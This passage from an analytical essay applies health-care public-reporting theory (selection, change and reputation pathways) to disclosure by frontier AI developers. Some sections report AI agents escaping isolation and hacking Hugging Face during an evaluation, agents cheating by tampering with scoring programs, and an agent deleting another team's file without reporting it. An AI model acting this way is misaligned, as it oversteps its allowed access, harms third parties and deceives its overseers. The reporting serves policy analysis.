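# Berwick, James and Coye's selection and change pathways applied to AI disclosure

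## The two pathways and how they map onto AI disclosure

Public reporting means publishing comparative information about how well named organisations perform. *The impact of Public Reporting on clinical outcomes* (Campanella, Vukovic and colleagues, 2016) traces the practice in health care to Florence Nightingale, who published death rates for military hospitals in 1863. The modern form dates from the late 1980s, when New York State began publishing death rates after coronary bypass surgery for each hospital and surgeon. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, now publish information about the safety of their products, partly because of laws and voluntary commitments. Whether this makes the models safer depends on what people do with the information, and health care researchers have worked on that problem for more than twenty years.

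The selection and change pathways come from a short paper in the journal *Medical Care* by three American physicians, Donald Berwick, Brent James and Molly Coye (2003). They asked how measuring the quality of care leads to better care, with a national system for measuring and reporting quality in the United States in mind. The system was meant to improve care, so its designers needed to understand how measurement could do that. Berwick, James and Coye argued that measurement was necessary for improvement but not sufficient. They sorted the uses of measurement into two "pathways", selection and change, which they considered different but linked, and able to reinforce each other. They called their research design a "descriptive, conceptual discussion", and the paper does not test its claims.

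### Selection and change

In the selection pathway, published results lead people to choose better performers. Someone measures several hospitals in the same way and publishes the figures. Patients read them and go to the hospital with the better record. The worse hospital loses business, which pushes it to improve. Chen (2010) describes much the same chain in *Public reporting of health system performance*, a review for a health agency in New South Wales. The pathway depends on the people who choose, and they need not be patients. In *Mechanisms and impact of public reporting on physicians and hospitals' performance*, Prang, Maritz and colleagues (2021) also include family doctors, specialists, hospitals and health plans among those who may act on a published result.

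In the change pathway, a hospital's managers and clinicians learn from measurement where it performs badly and change the way they work. No patient has to go elsewhere. Nobody outside the hospital has to see the figures either, as Bevan and Hamblin (2009) point out in *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*. On their reading, the pathway assumes that providers are "knights", people whose altruism and professionalism are incentive enough once they know that something is wrong.

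In an invented example, two hospitals treat 1,000 patients each. At one, 2 per cent of patients have complications, and at the other 6 per cent do, for a total of 80 patients. If 400 patients move from the worse hospital to the better one and neither hospital changes its care, the total falls to 64. If no patients move but the worse hospital cuts its rate to 4 per cent, the total falls to 60. The selection pathway includes both the movement of the 400 patients and anything the worse hospital does in response to losing them.

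That last step joins the two pathways, because a hospital that has lost patients still has to find out what it does badly and reorganise its work. Prang and colleagues attribute the link to providers' wish to keep or increase their market share. Kast, Otten and colleagues (2023), in *Web-Based Public Reporting as a Decision-Making Tool*, write that comparison gives providers the opportunity to improve, while consumers' power to choose gives them the motive. Other readers of the 2003 paper leave the market out of the change pathway. In Campanella and colleagues' version, finding a deficit is enough by itself to engage the professional motivation of clinicians and organisations.

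If the motive for improving is market share, the change pathway should weaken wherever customers don't react, but if it is professional pride, an organisation could improve from confidential results alone.

Berwick, James and Coye concluded that neither pathway worked reliably at the time. The people who could drive selection lacked the skill, knowledge and motivation to use data to choose among competing providers. On the change pathway, health care organisations and professions lacked the capacity to lead change and improvement. Berwick and colleagues attributed these problems only partly to a shortage of uniform, simple and reliable measures, so better statistics alone would not have fixed them. One can add that a lack of capacity inside organisations threatens the selection pathway too, since a hospital that loses patients and does not know how to improve will only get smaller.

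Later theorists subdivided the change pathway by motive. Tobler and Stummer (2022), in *Effects of Public Reporting Programs*, describe a 2014 division into three: managers use results to direct resources, organisations seek social legitimacy, and professionals respond to pressure from within their profession.

Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler (2005), in *Hospital Performance Reports*, gave evidence for a reputation pathway, in which organisations improve to protect their public image even if no customer leaves. Like selection, this pathway needs publication, because a confidential result does not damage an organisation's reputation.

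### What frontier developers disclose, and who receives it

AI disclosure here means information about models, tests, safeguards or incidents that an AI developer gives to the public or a government. Most of it comes in three forms. A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities, risks, test results and safeguards, usually published when the model is released. A safety framework is a published policy on which dangers the developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. An incident report describes something that has gone wrong and normally goes to a government office.

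Three American states, California, New York and Illinois, have passed AI disclosure laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes them as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's law, SB 53, came first. It took effect in January 2026, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026), and the Illinois law starts in 2027. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and any developer releasing a new frontier model to publish a transparency report. Reports of critical safety incidents go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the public cannot obtain them under California's public records law.

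New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. In the spring of 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments that align it with California's statute (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). According to the law firm Davis Polk, the heaviest duties fall on "large frontier developers", who must publish a safety framework and follow it.

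The law's thresholds are high. According to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), a model counts as a "frontier model" if its training used more than 10^26 computing operations, and a frontier developer counts as large if its annual revenue is more than $500 million. All frontier developers, large or not, must publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. The state's public records law exempts those incident reports.

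New York was still preparing for the law in late 2026. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services opened registration for large developers in November and will oversee incident reporting. The attorney general announced an enforcement unit the same month, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

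The European Union's July 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary. Signing it gives a developer a recognised way to show that it meets its duties under the EU's AI Act. Signatories to the chapter on safety and security send the European Commission's AI Office their framework, a report on each model that poses systemic risk, and reports of serious incidents. They publish only summaries of the frameworks and model reports, and only where publication helps to assess or reduce the risks.

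The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026, is voluntary too. Reuters reported in early December that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Those steps concern internal control and checking, and none gives customers information.

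Much AI disclosure goes only to officials, which limits the pathways it can serve. Customers cannot base their choices on a report that the state keeps confidential, and such a report does not embarrass anyone either. It can still support the change pathway if writing it makes the developer investigate its own failure. The official who reads it may also act on it, but that is regulation, which Hibbard and colleagues list as a driver of quality separate from professionalism and market forces.

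Some of the most important information in these reports may concern models that no customer has used. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, describes how, in July 2026, OpenAI was evaluating the hacking skills of a group of AI agents, most of them running on an unreleased research model. The agents were supposed to stay isolated from one another, but they found a way to communicate, got access to the internet together and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

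There is a case for keeping some of this information private. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) compares four levels of publicity for reviews that outside experts carry out at AI companies, from no public information about the review to a detailed report. With no publication, outsiders cannot judge the scope or quality of the review, and the developer faces no public pressure to address serious concerns. But publishing findings also carries risks, and a developer may be more willing to let reviewers in if disclosure is limited. More publicity could therefore mean fewer reviews, and so less information for the change pathway.

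### The health care terms and their AI counterparts

Nobody appears to have published work applying Berwick, James and Coye's framework to AI by name, so the correspondences below are an inference. Their assumptions are familiar from work on AI transparency, however. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), a scorecard of how open AI companies are, describes transparency as helping customers and investors make decisions. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) counts such measurement among the mechanisms that shape companies.

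| Element | Health care | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chooser | Patient, or a doctor or health plan that steers the patient | Person, business or public body that picks a model, or a software firm that picks one for its users |
| Provider | Hospital, clinic or doctor | Frontier developer |
| Quality measure | Deaths, complications, infections, waiting times | Safety test results, strength of safeguards, number and severity of incidents |
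| Published report | Report card, star rating, comparison website | System card, safety framework, outside scorecard |
| What a poor performer stands to lose | Patients | Users, contracts and revenue |
| Improvement | Fewer deaths and complications, better clinical routines | Models that do less harm, stronger safeguards, more thorough testing |

In the selection pathway, a bank that wants an AI agent to handle customer accounts might compare what several developers have published about how often their models ignore instructions or leak data, then buy the model with the best record. Other buyers would do the same, and the developers who lost contracts would put more work into safety. In the change pathway, a developer might find in its own tests before release that a model gives dangerous help with some kind of request. Its staff would retrain the model or add a filter, then test again. In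 the reputation pathway, a newspaper might report the poor result, and the developer would fix the fault to protect its public image, even though it had lost no contracts.

### Graham on why disclosure is slow to work

Mary Graham's essay *Disclosure Dilemmas* (2023) comes closest to applying the framework to AI disclosure, though it never mentions the framework. Graham wrote it shortly after President Biden announced that seven leading AI companies had committed to greater transparency. She placed the announcement in a tradition of American disclosure rules, from the financial reporting of the 1930s to safety ratings on new cars and nutrition labels on food. All of these rules rest on the idea that standardised, comparable information will guide consumers' choices and so lead companies to make safer products.

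These are nearly the same two steps. *Exploring the transparency mechanism and evaluating the effect of public reporting* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2015) presents the 2003 framework alongside the "transparency action cycle" of the political scientist Archon Fung, with whom Graham had written a book on disclosure policy. In that cycle, the users of information change their behaviour first, and the disclosers change theirs only in response, to improve their competitive position. In Berwick, James and Coye's framework, organisations can also start improving without any push from customers, so Graham's account corresponds most closely to the whole selection pathway.

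Each step can fail, and the failures Graham lists resemble the two barriers Berwick and colleagues described in 2003. Companies may release information that people cannot find, use or understand. Consumers may have no real alternative, or may lack the time or interest to switch to a safer product. Even if they switch, companies may lack the capacity or interest to reduce the risk. Graham adds some political hazards that the two barriers do not cover. Disclosure rules are compromises, and companies can influence how the rules are designed in their own favour. Companies may also game the rules by improving the reported measure without improving what it stands for.

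She concludes that disclosure can take "years or decades" to produce safer products. The main example is corporate financial reporting. The Securities Acts of 1933 and 1934 did not at first standardise reports, and they left out railroads and banks. Felix Frankfurter, then an adviser to President Roosevelt, called the requirement "a modest first installment". Over the following decades, investors came to rely on the data and supported its expansion, while accountants, auditors and rating agencies acquired a stake in the system. Successive crises led Congress to tighten it.

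The example is better evidence that disclosure rules take time to improve than that AI disclosure will succeed. Financial reporting is a success story, and investors read disclosures unusually closely because their own money is at risk. Part of the improvement came only after crises, which is an uncomfortable precedent for AI, where the harm might be a cyberattack or a biological weapon. AI developers also replace their leading models within months, so a reporting rule that needs a decade to mature would have to be useful for products very unlike those it began with. Graham acknowledged that AI was advancing rapidly and that its risks were uncertain, and asked for constant monitoring of the rules and frequent updates. Her proposed test is whether public information "gains in scope, accuracy, and use over time". California's law took effect about two and a half years after the announcement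 that prompted the essay, and New York's follows a year later.

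## What happened when hospitals' results were published

Pregnant women have months to choose a hospital, and caesarean rates differ widely between American hospitals, so they should be well placed to use published hospital data. Gourevitch, Mehrotra and colleagues, in *Does comparing cesarean delivery rates influence women's choice of obstetric hospital?* (2019), tested the selection pathway on 18,293 users of the Ovia Health apps. A randomly chosen group got a tool for comparing hospitals' caesarean rates. The tool changed women's perceptions but not where they gave birth. Of the women with the tool, 6.8 per cent chose a hospital with a low rate, against 7.0 per cent of those without it, a difference well within chance.

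An earlier survey of 6,141 users of the pregnancy app, *How do pregnant women use quality measures when choosing their obstetric provider?* (Gourevitch, Mehrotra and colleagues, 2017), suggests why. The published figures rated hospitals, but 73.2 per cent of the women put their choice of obstetrician or midwife ahead of their choice of hospital. Many did not believe that a hospital's score had any bearing on the care they would get.

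Results are better in some other settings. Prang and colleagues include a randomised trial from Eindhoven in the Netherlands, in which family doctors received report cards on hospitals. For breast cancer, the doctors referred about 1 per cent more patients to a hospital for each additional percentage point it scored on medical effectiveness. The cards made no difference to referrals for cataracts or for hip and knee replacements. In a Michigan experiment, people with access to quality reports chose family doctors with higher patient satisfaction, but not those with better clinical scores. This is a form of selection, but it gives doctors little reason to improve their clinical care.

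Such small shifts rarely show up in hospitals' share of patients. In New York, the number of bypass operations at better- and worse-performing hospitals hardly changed in the first four years of reporting, according to a study that Campanella and colleagues reviewed. California also published bypass death rates, and *Incorporating health care quality into health antitrust law* found no significant change in the market share of the state's high-quality hospitals. *The Evidence That Publishing Patient Care Performance Data Improves Quality of Care* (Fung, Lim and colleagues, 2008) found a modest link between published results and people's choice of health plan, but an inconsistent link for hospitals and individual doctors.

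### New York's falling death rates

If patients mostly don't switch hospitals, any improvement has to come from the hospitals themselves. New York's heart surgery reports are the most famous example. Campanella and colleagues record that the state's risk-adjusted death rate after bypass surgery, which allows for how ill patients were beforehand, fell by 41 per cent, from 4.17 per cent in 1989 to 2.45 per cent in 1992.

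The unadjusted rate fell by only about half as much, from 3.52 to 2.78 per cent. The rest of the improvement depends on hospital records showing that patients had become sicker. They may have, but if hospitals had just begun to record more risk factors, the adjusted rate would have fallen even if no more patients survived. The worst-performing hospitals improved most, from 7.12 to 2.77 per cent. The reports may have contributed to this, but some improvement would be expected by chance, because some hospitals land in the bottom group after an unusually bad spell and look better afterwards whatever they do.

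A before-and-after comparison also leaves out what happened in places that did not publish results. Ghali, Ash and colleagues found in *Statewide quality improvement initiatives and mortality after cardiac surgery* that deaths after bypass surgery fell in Massachusetts too, which had no statewide reporting of results. Among patients in Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, they found broadly similar trends in the states they studied and in the country as a whole.

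Another Medicare comparison in Campanella and colleagues' review is more favourable to New York. Between 1987 and 1992, deaths within 30 days of surgery fell by 33 per cent in New York and 19 per cent nationally. If New York would otherwise have followed the national trend, more than half of its improvement would have happened without the reports, but the reports may have caused a substantial part of it. New Jersey's results give some support to the idea that reporting had an effect. In Hannan, *Provider profiling and quality improvement efforts in coronary artery bypass graft surgery*, New Jersey was the only region to start a programme between 1994 and 1999, and the only one whose risk-adjusted death rate changed much over those years.

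Even if the effect was real, we could not tell which pathway produced it, because the reports gave hospitals information and bad publicity at the same time. Bevan and Hamblin cite Mark Chassin's account of how four New York hospitals went about improving, in which market forces "played no role". Almost all the hospitals that used the data were ones the state had named as poor performers, while mediocre hospitals with the same rich data mostly did not use it.

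In Ontario, by contrast, risk-adjusted deaths after bypass surgery fell by 29 per cent when hospitals began to receive confidential reports, and did not fall further when the reports became public. During the confidential period, deaths in hospital also fell faster in Ontario than in the rest of Canada. This is probably the best evidence that the change pathway can work without publication, although publication came second, when deaths had less room to fall further.

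### The Wisconsin experiment

To separate the effect of information from that of publicity, researchers need to compare hospitals that receive the same information about their results under different conditions. Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler's *Does Publicizing Hospital Performance Stimulate Quality Improvement Efforts?* (2003) made this comparison in Wisconsin. In autumn 2001 the Alliance, a group of employers who buy health care together, published a report on 24 hospitals around Madison. It rated deaths and complications as better than expected, as expected or worse than expected, and listed the best hospitals at the top under a band of colour. The Alliance put the report in the local newspaper, and some of its employers posted it to their workers' homes.

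Hibbard and colleagues randomly assigned the state's other 98 general hospitals either to receive a private report on their own performance or to receive nothing. After excluding seven hospitals with inadequate data, they had 115 to compare, including those whose results were published. About nine months after publication, they asked the hospitals what they were doing to improve, and two years after publication they looked at the hospitals' results.

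| Measure | Public report | Private report | No report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of improvement activities in obstetrics, out of 7 | 3.4 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Average number in cardiac care, out of 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Hospitals with poor obstetric scores that were working to reduce haemorrhage after delivery | 88% | 27% | 9% |
| Hospitals with poor obstetric scores that still had them two years later | 1 of 8 | Two-thirds of 15 | Almost two-thirds of 12 |

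Managers in the private group received the same detailed report on their own hospital as managers in the public group, but somewhat less information about how their peers had done. The change pathway alone cannot explain why the public group worked harder, because both groups should have worked equally hard if learning about a fault were enough to make a hospital fix it. Greater trust in the report cannot explain the difference either, because the public group's managers were the most sceptical of the data, especially those at hospitals with the worst scores.

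The public group does not seem to have been motivated by fear of losing patients. Hibbard and colleagues looked at 2,234 hospital stays in the year before the report and the year after it, and found no movement towards the high-rated hospitals or away from the low-rated ones. Managers had not expected any. Managers of hospitals with poor scores thought the report would damage their hospitals' public image, but scores were unrelated to the changes managers expected in market share.

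The hospitals were right to worry about their image, at least for a while. Before publication, 40 per cent of people surveyed could correctly name a lower-rated hospital. Among those who had come across the report, 63 per cent could do so soon after publication and 46 per cent two years later. Only 4 per cent of this group had used the report early on to choose or recommend a hospital, but many had talked about it. So the hospitals in the public report acted on information that others mostly ignored, even though they weren't losing business. This is the main argument for a reputation pathway.

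The argument has weak points. The 24 hospitals in the public report were included because of their location, not randomly assigned, and the Alliance's earlier work may have made them more attentive to quality. Few hospitals performed poorly. In one analysis that allowed for hospital size, the private group improved about as much as the public group, and both improved more than the hospitals with no report. The public group improved more than the private group only when Hibbard and colleagues excluded one large regional hospital that had got worse. Excluding an inconvenient case after seeing the results is a concern, and the private group's gains are some evidence that confidential feedback helps.

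The local market also made selection unlikely. More than 85 per cent of doctors in the area belonged to arrangements that tied them to one hospital, so a patient who wanted to change hospital would usually have had to change doctor. Hibbard and colleagues accept that a similar report might affect market share elsewhere.

### England's star ratings

Bevan and Hamblin concluded from this research that a system of measurement should rank organisations, reach the public, be easy to understand and be followed by reports that show who has improved. England's National Health Service met all four conditions from 2001 to 2005, when it rated its hospitals, and later its ambulance services, from zero to three stars. The health secretary called the first twelve hospitals with no stars the "dirty dozen", and six of their chief executives lost their jobs. Wales and Scotland set targets but avoided rankings,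 assuming that a service that knew it was falling short would try to improve.

Ambulance services can be compared fairly directly because all four countries of the United Kingdom adopted the same target of reaching 75 per cent of calls that might be immediately life-threatening within eight minutes. Only three English services met it in 2000–01, but 26 out of 31 did by 2004–05. The other three countries stayed below 60 per cent on average. After the Welsh service missed the target, the Welsh government lowered it to 65 per cent and then to 60 per cent, and the service missed those targets too. In England, performance on less urgent calls, which had no eight-minute target in the star ratings, barely changed.

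Some of the English improvement was false. Inspectors found that around a third of services had "corrected" response times, often changing them from just over eight minutes to just under. They estimated that the most dramatic corrections added at most 6 per cent to a service's performance, while the reported gains were as high as 20 per cent. A harder problem is that services decided for themselves which calls were life-threatening, and the share they put in that category varied fivefold.

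Most of the gain was probably real, but it is less clear that reputation caused it. A chief executive whose organisation got no stars faced dismissal as well as embarrassment, and Bevan and Hamblin say that separating the two effects needs more research. In the smaller Wisconsin experiment, nobody's job formally depended on the report, so it is better evidence on reputation, even though the English effect was larger.

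### Why the reviews disagree

Cochrane's *Impact of public release of performance data* (2018) found only 12 studies good enough to include. They gave low-certainty evidence that publishing results makes little or no difference to patients' choices or providers' performance, and may slightly improve some patient outcomes. Three years later, Prang and colleagues reviewed 45 studies and reported mostly positive effects. They found positive effects in 5 of 10 studies on selection, 15 of 21 on improvement work by clinics and hospitals, and 10 of 19 on clinical outcomes.

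Much of the disagreement comes from which study designs each review included. The Cochrane review included trials, studies that compared changes with those in a control group, and studies that followed a trend over many points before and after publication. Prang and colleagues also included cohort studies, one-off surveys and before-and-after comparisons with no control group, which have the same weaknesses as the New York figures. Three of their five positive studies on selection used designs that Cochrane would have excluded. The other two were the Dutch and Michigan experiments, each of which found an effect on one measure and none on another.

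The conclusions also depend on how Prang and colleagues counted the studies. They called evidence "moderate" if more than half of the studies showed significant positive effects, regardless of the size of the study or the effect. They gave selection that grade although exactly half of its studies showed such effects. They also described the results on clinical outcomes as mostly positive, but only six of the 16 studies on deaths were. Three of the papers on doctors' prescribing appear to come from a single Chinese trial.

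Campanella and colleagues pooled ten studies and found that the risk of death was 15 per cent lower with public reporting. Pooling avoids the counting problem, but the results varied greatly from study to study, and the design problem remains because all the studies in their review were cohort studies. The reviews agree most about hospitals' efforts to improve. Fung and colleagues also concluded that publication stimulates this work, and they too were unsure how much patients gain from it.

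Recent data from stroke care show how easily a comparison can make public reporting look more effective than it is when hospitals choose whether to take part. Mullen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Public Reporting of Quality and Clinical Outcomes*, studied 501,763 patients at 2,423 American hospitals in the American Heart Association's Get With The Guidelines–Stroke registry. Since 2019 these hospitals have been able to choose whether the association publishes their scores on seven measures of care. Patients received all the measured care that applied to them in 95.2 per cent of cases at hospitals that published their scores, and in 92.3 per cent at hospitals that did not. Clinical outcomes were broadly similar.

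The hospitals that published were already better. In 2018, before the programme started, 76 per cent of them had won a quality award from the registry, against 38 per cent of the others. Mullen and colleagues therefore could not say whether publishing improved anything. They also point out that a hospital can look below average in the published data and still be better than many hospitals that stayed out. Participation more than doubled after *US News & World Report* offered hospitals credit in its rankings for taking part, so reputation can affect whether hospitals publish as well as what happens afterwards.

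### Patients whom surgeons avoid

A surgeon can lower a published death rate by operating better or by declining the patients most likely to die. Declining them is a dangerous form of gaming, because a patient who gets no operation isn't counted in the surgeon's figures. Risk adjustment is supposed to remove the temptation, but it only works if surgeons believe they will get full credit for taking on hard cases.

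Prang and colleagues include a study that compared New York, which began publishing surgeons' results, with states that did not. After publication began, racial and ethnic gaps in who received bypass surgery widened in New York by 2.0 to 3.4 percentage points relative to those states. This was probably because surgeons avoided patients they thought were high-risk, and minority patients were more often among them. Average results for patients who did have surgery could improve meanwhile.

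Researchers still disagree about how often surgeons avoid high-risk patients. Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues (2026), in *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery*, list avoidance among the drawbacks of reporting, along with less willingness to try new techniques. But the Medicare study that found a 33 per cent fall in deaths in New York found no evidence that high-risk patients had lost access to surgery or had to leave the state, according to *Publishing CABG results may mean better outcomes*. In England, the bowel cancer patients surgeons operated on were at just as high a risk after publication as before, and deaths within 90 days fell from 2.8 to 2.1 per cent. Cochrane found no evidence on harms because none of the 12 studies it reviewed had measured them.

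Hospitals can also keep a death out of the published figures by discharging the patient before it happens. Cleveland published deaths in hospital, and the rate for heart attack patients fell by 4.1 percentage points. But the death rate after discharge rose by 3.0 points, and the rate over the full 30 days did not change significantly. The published rate made hospitals look much safer than they had become, whether or not they sent patients home earlier on purpose.

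Bevan and Hamblin doubt that anyone can remove the incentive to game a measure, because a measure that gives people no reason to cheat is unlikely to be taken seriously. They would rather plan for gaming and also measure the outcome. For ambulances, that would mean recording how many cardiac arrest patients regain a pulse, as well as how quickly the crew arrived.

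## Selection: can customers reward safer AI developers?

Most people can switch AI developers more easily than hospitals. A consumer can install another app in a minute, and according to Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* (2026), switching between models costs a company close to nothing. So patients' reluctance to act on published results, seen even in randomised trials, may not carry over to AI customers.

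Even when buyers can switch easily, their choices will push developers to make models safer only if other conditions hold. Developers' safety results must be comparable, and buyers must see and understand them. Buyers must also care about the risk the results measure and have a safer product that does the same job. Finally, a developer must stand to lose more from buyers leaving than it would spend on making its models safer.

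### Comparing developers

Most public data on the safety of AI models come from the developers' own tests, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). If two developers run different tests, a buyer cannot rank them by reading their system cards. In December 2026, the AI security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which avoids this problem by running the same tests on many developers' models.

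One of its 17 benchmarks measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores their work. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios, with five runs of each variant. In one case, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

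Cheating rates differ widely between models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 per cent. InternetUA reports rates of 4.1 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9 per cent for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. A buyer could use these figures without training in statistics. Gray Swan also keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data, which makes one way of gaming the test harder.

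Judging by Google's two results, a customer who moves from Gemini 3.8 Flash to Gemini 4 Neon gets a model that cheats much less. But Google keeps the customer, so the move reduces harm without putting much pressure on Google.

The scores also cover only the models that Gray Swan tested. OpenAI has the lowest cheating rate, but most of its agents that broke into Hugging Face were running on an unreleased model that no buyer could have looked up. InternetUA calls that break-in cheating too, because the agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

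### An experiment with good and bad AI systems

In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) tested whether people can use such figures. Each of the 330 participants made 30 decisions about whether a skin image showed cancer, whether to approve a loan, and whether a hotel review was genuine. Each time, participants could decide for themselves or hand the decision to one of ten simulated AI systems. They earned money for every right answer.

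Good systems were right 90 per cent of the time and bad ones 15 per cent. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten systems were bad. Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others also saw an accuracy score, but a third of the bad systems scored as well as the good ones. A final group of 30 people, who faced nine bad systems, saw both the accuracy score and the quality of the data behind each system. Together, these were enough to identify the good system with certainty.

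| Bad systems out of ten | Chance that a system with a high accuracy score is good | Extra right answers per ten decisions when people saw accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 in 8 | 1.2 |
| 6 | 4 in 6 | 0.8 |
| 9 | 1 in 4 | 0.3 (within chance) |

Erlei and colleagues found that accuracy scores did not make people use AI more often, but helped them avoid bad systems. In the middle case, with six bad systems in the pool, the scores also changed whether using AI was worthwhile. The researchers expected people to be right about 55 per cent of the time on their own. A system picked at random would be right 45 per cent of the time, and one picked from those with high accuracy scores 65 per cent. With nine bad systems, even those with high scores were usually bad, and people still used them too often.

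Participants with full information almost always avoided the bad systems. Yet they handed over only 57.7 per cent of their decisions, and earned about 20 per cent less than they would have by always using the good system. Erlei and colleagues suggest that overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust may explain this. Selection therefore worked only in part, because participants picked the better product when they used one, but its developer would have won much less business than the product's quality merited.

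The experiment tested only quality that affects the user. A participant who chose a bad system lost money, and nobody else suffered. Erlei and colleagues left out robustness, fairness and alignment with human values, and their labels were short and always true. The results therefore give some reason to think that buyers would act on a simple, honest score for cheating, because cheating wastes their time and money. The experiment didn't test whether buyers would give up anything to protect strangers.

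### When disclosure changes nothing

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "impact gap" for the problem Graham described, in which companies publish accurate information and still do not change. The paper covers rules that require developers to describe their training data, but its argument also applies to safety information.

The 50 disclosure forms for American federal home loans overwhelm buyers and do not curb predatory lending. Full accounts of how developers collect and process data would also overwhelm most consumers. Shen and colleagues would prefer disclosure rules to serve journalists, academics and non-profit groups, who can turn the details into advice. Gray Swan's tracker does something similar for safety tests.

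Buyers may also have no better alternative. Most developers train their models on as much of the internet as they can get. Every model that writes news well may have been trained on copyrighted articles, so a customer who objects would have to do without one.

Companies may also respond to disclosure rules in the wrong way. When American food labels had to disclose sesame, more products listed it as an ingredient, because companies were unlikely to be penalized for over-reporting. An AI developer could likewise publish a list of thousands of data sources from which readers learn almost nothing, or relabel its data instead of using less sensitive material.

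The shortage of alternatives matters less for cheating, because Gray Swan found very different rates of cheating among products that do similar work. Customers have less choice when the danger comes from the ability they want. For example, a company that needs a model to find flaws in its software cannot avoid the risk by choosing a model that does this poorly.

### Consumers after the Pentagon dispute

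In early 2026 many consumers turned against OpenAI and towards Anthropic. Anthropic had refused to loosen its safeguards for military use of its model Claude. On February 27, it lost its contract with the US defence department, which also blacklisted the company, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026). The same day, OpenAI announced a deal to replace Anthropic in the department's classified systems.

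Americans' removals of the ChatGPT app rose by 295 per cent from Friday to Saturday, according to Sensor Tower (2026), an app research firm. From Saturday to the following Tuesday, daily removals averaged three times their level over the previous 30 days. Republic World (2026) reported from the same firm's data that ChatGPT downloads fell by 13 per cent on Saturday and another 5 per cent on Sunday. Claude became the most popular iPhone app in the United States, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that one-star reviews of ChatGPT in Apple's store rose by 775 per cent.

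We can't tell from these growth rates what share of ChatGPT's users left or how many came back. Some people who installed Claude probably kept both apps. But consumers can act quickly when they care about something.

These customers were reacting to news about a contract and a public argument over principle, not to AI disclosure. Safeguards were part of that argument, and Anthropic's refusal to weaken them won it customers, which is close to what the selection pathway requires. But customers didn't have to compare how safe the two companies' models were, and the episode gives no evidence that any of them did.

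### Companies

Business customers matter more to developers' revenue, but their behaviour is harder to link to the dispute. Ramp, an expense management company, tracks which AI developers its customers pay. Kharazian (2026) reported in *Anthropic's breakout month* that 19.5 per cent of these customers paid Anthropic in January 2026, up from 16.7 per cent a month earlier and about 4 per cent a year earlier. By April the share had risen to 34.4 per cent, passing OpenAI's 32.3 per cent.

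The dispute may have contributed, but Anthropic was already growing quickly before it. OpenAI also did not lose many business customers straight away. Its share was 35.9 per cent in January, and Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026) reports a fall of 2.9 per cent in April. If that means percentage points, OpenAI lost less than one point in February and March together. Anthropic's share reached 43.8 per cent in August, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*.

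A company can also try a safer developer without leaving its current one. Kharazian found that 16 per cent of businesses paid both OpenAI and Anthropic in January. These businesses made up about four in five of Anthropic's business customers. The Decoder (2026) points out that Ramp's index counts which companies pay a developer, not how much they spend, so it would not show these customers moving most of their work from one developer to the other. The index's sample is also mostly American.

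Price also influences which models companies choose. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* describes many businesses as sensitive to the cost of the best models and attracted to cheaper ones for some tasks, though this had not visibly hurt OpenAI or Anthropic. In the spring, services offering cheap open models were among the fastest-growing sellers on Ramp. Open models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were later among the worst cheaters in Gray Swan's tests. A company that chooses a model by price may therefore get a less safe one, unless it counts losses from cheating as part of the price.

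### Governments

The defence department was also a customer, and it used its buying power against a developer that would not loosen a safeguard. Buyers can use selection to reward whatever they want, and in this case the department, the largest buyer, wanted the opposite of what many consumers did from the same company.

Other public bodies want more safety information but have trouble getting it. The GovAI Coalition, a group of more than 600 American public-sector organisations, asks AI sellers to fill in a fact sheet with 23 open questions. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) draws on 39 completed sheets and interviews with nine people from sellers and ten from public bodies. Officials wanted the sheets to help them judge risks before buying, but sellers often treated the sheets as marketing or as a low-risk formality. Many answers lacked the detail about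 design, testing and oversight that officials needed. The coalition mainly checks whether the sheets are complete, not whether they are accurate.

Kuehnert and colleagues still think the sheets are useful for starting a conversation in which officials can ask for more. Their sellers were mostly small firms with products such as tools for evaluating proposals, so the findings may not hold for frontier developers. But the findings also reveal another obstacle. A city that buys an application may never choose the model inside it, because the seller already has.

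### What lost customers cost a developer

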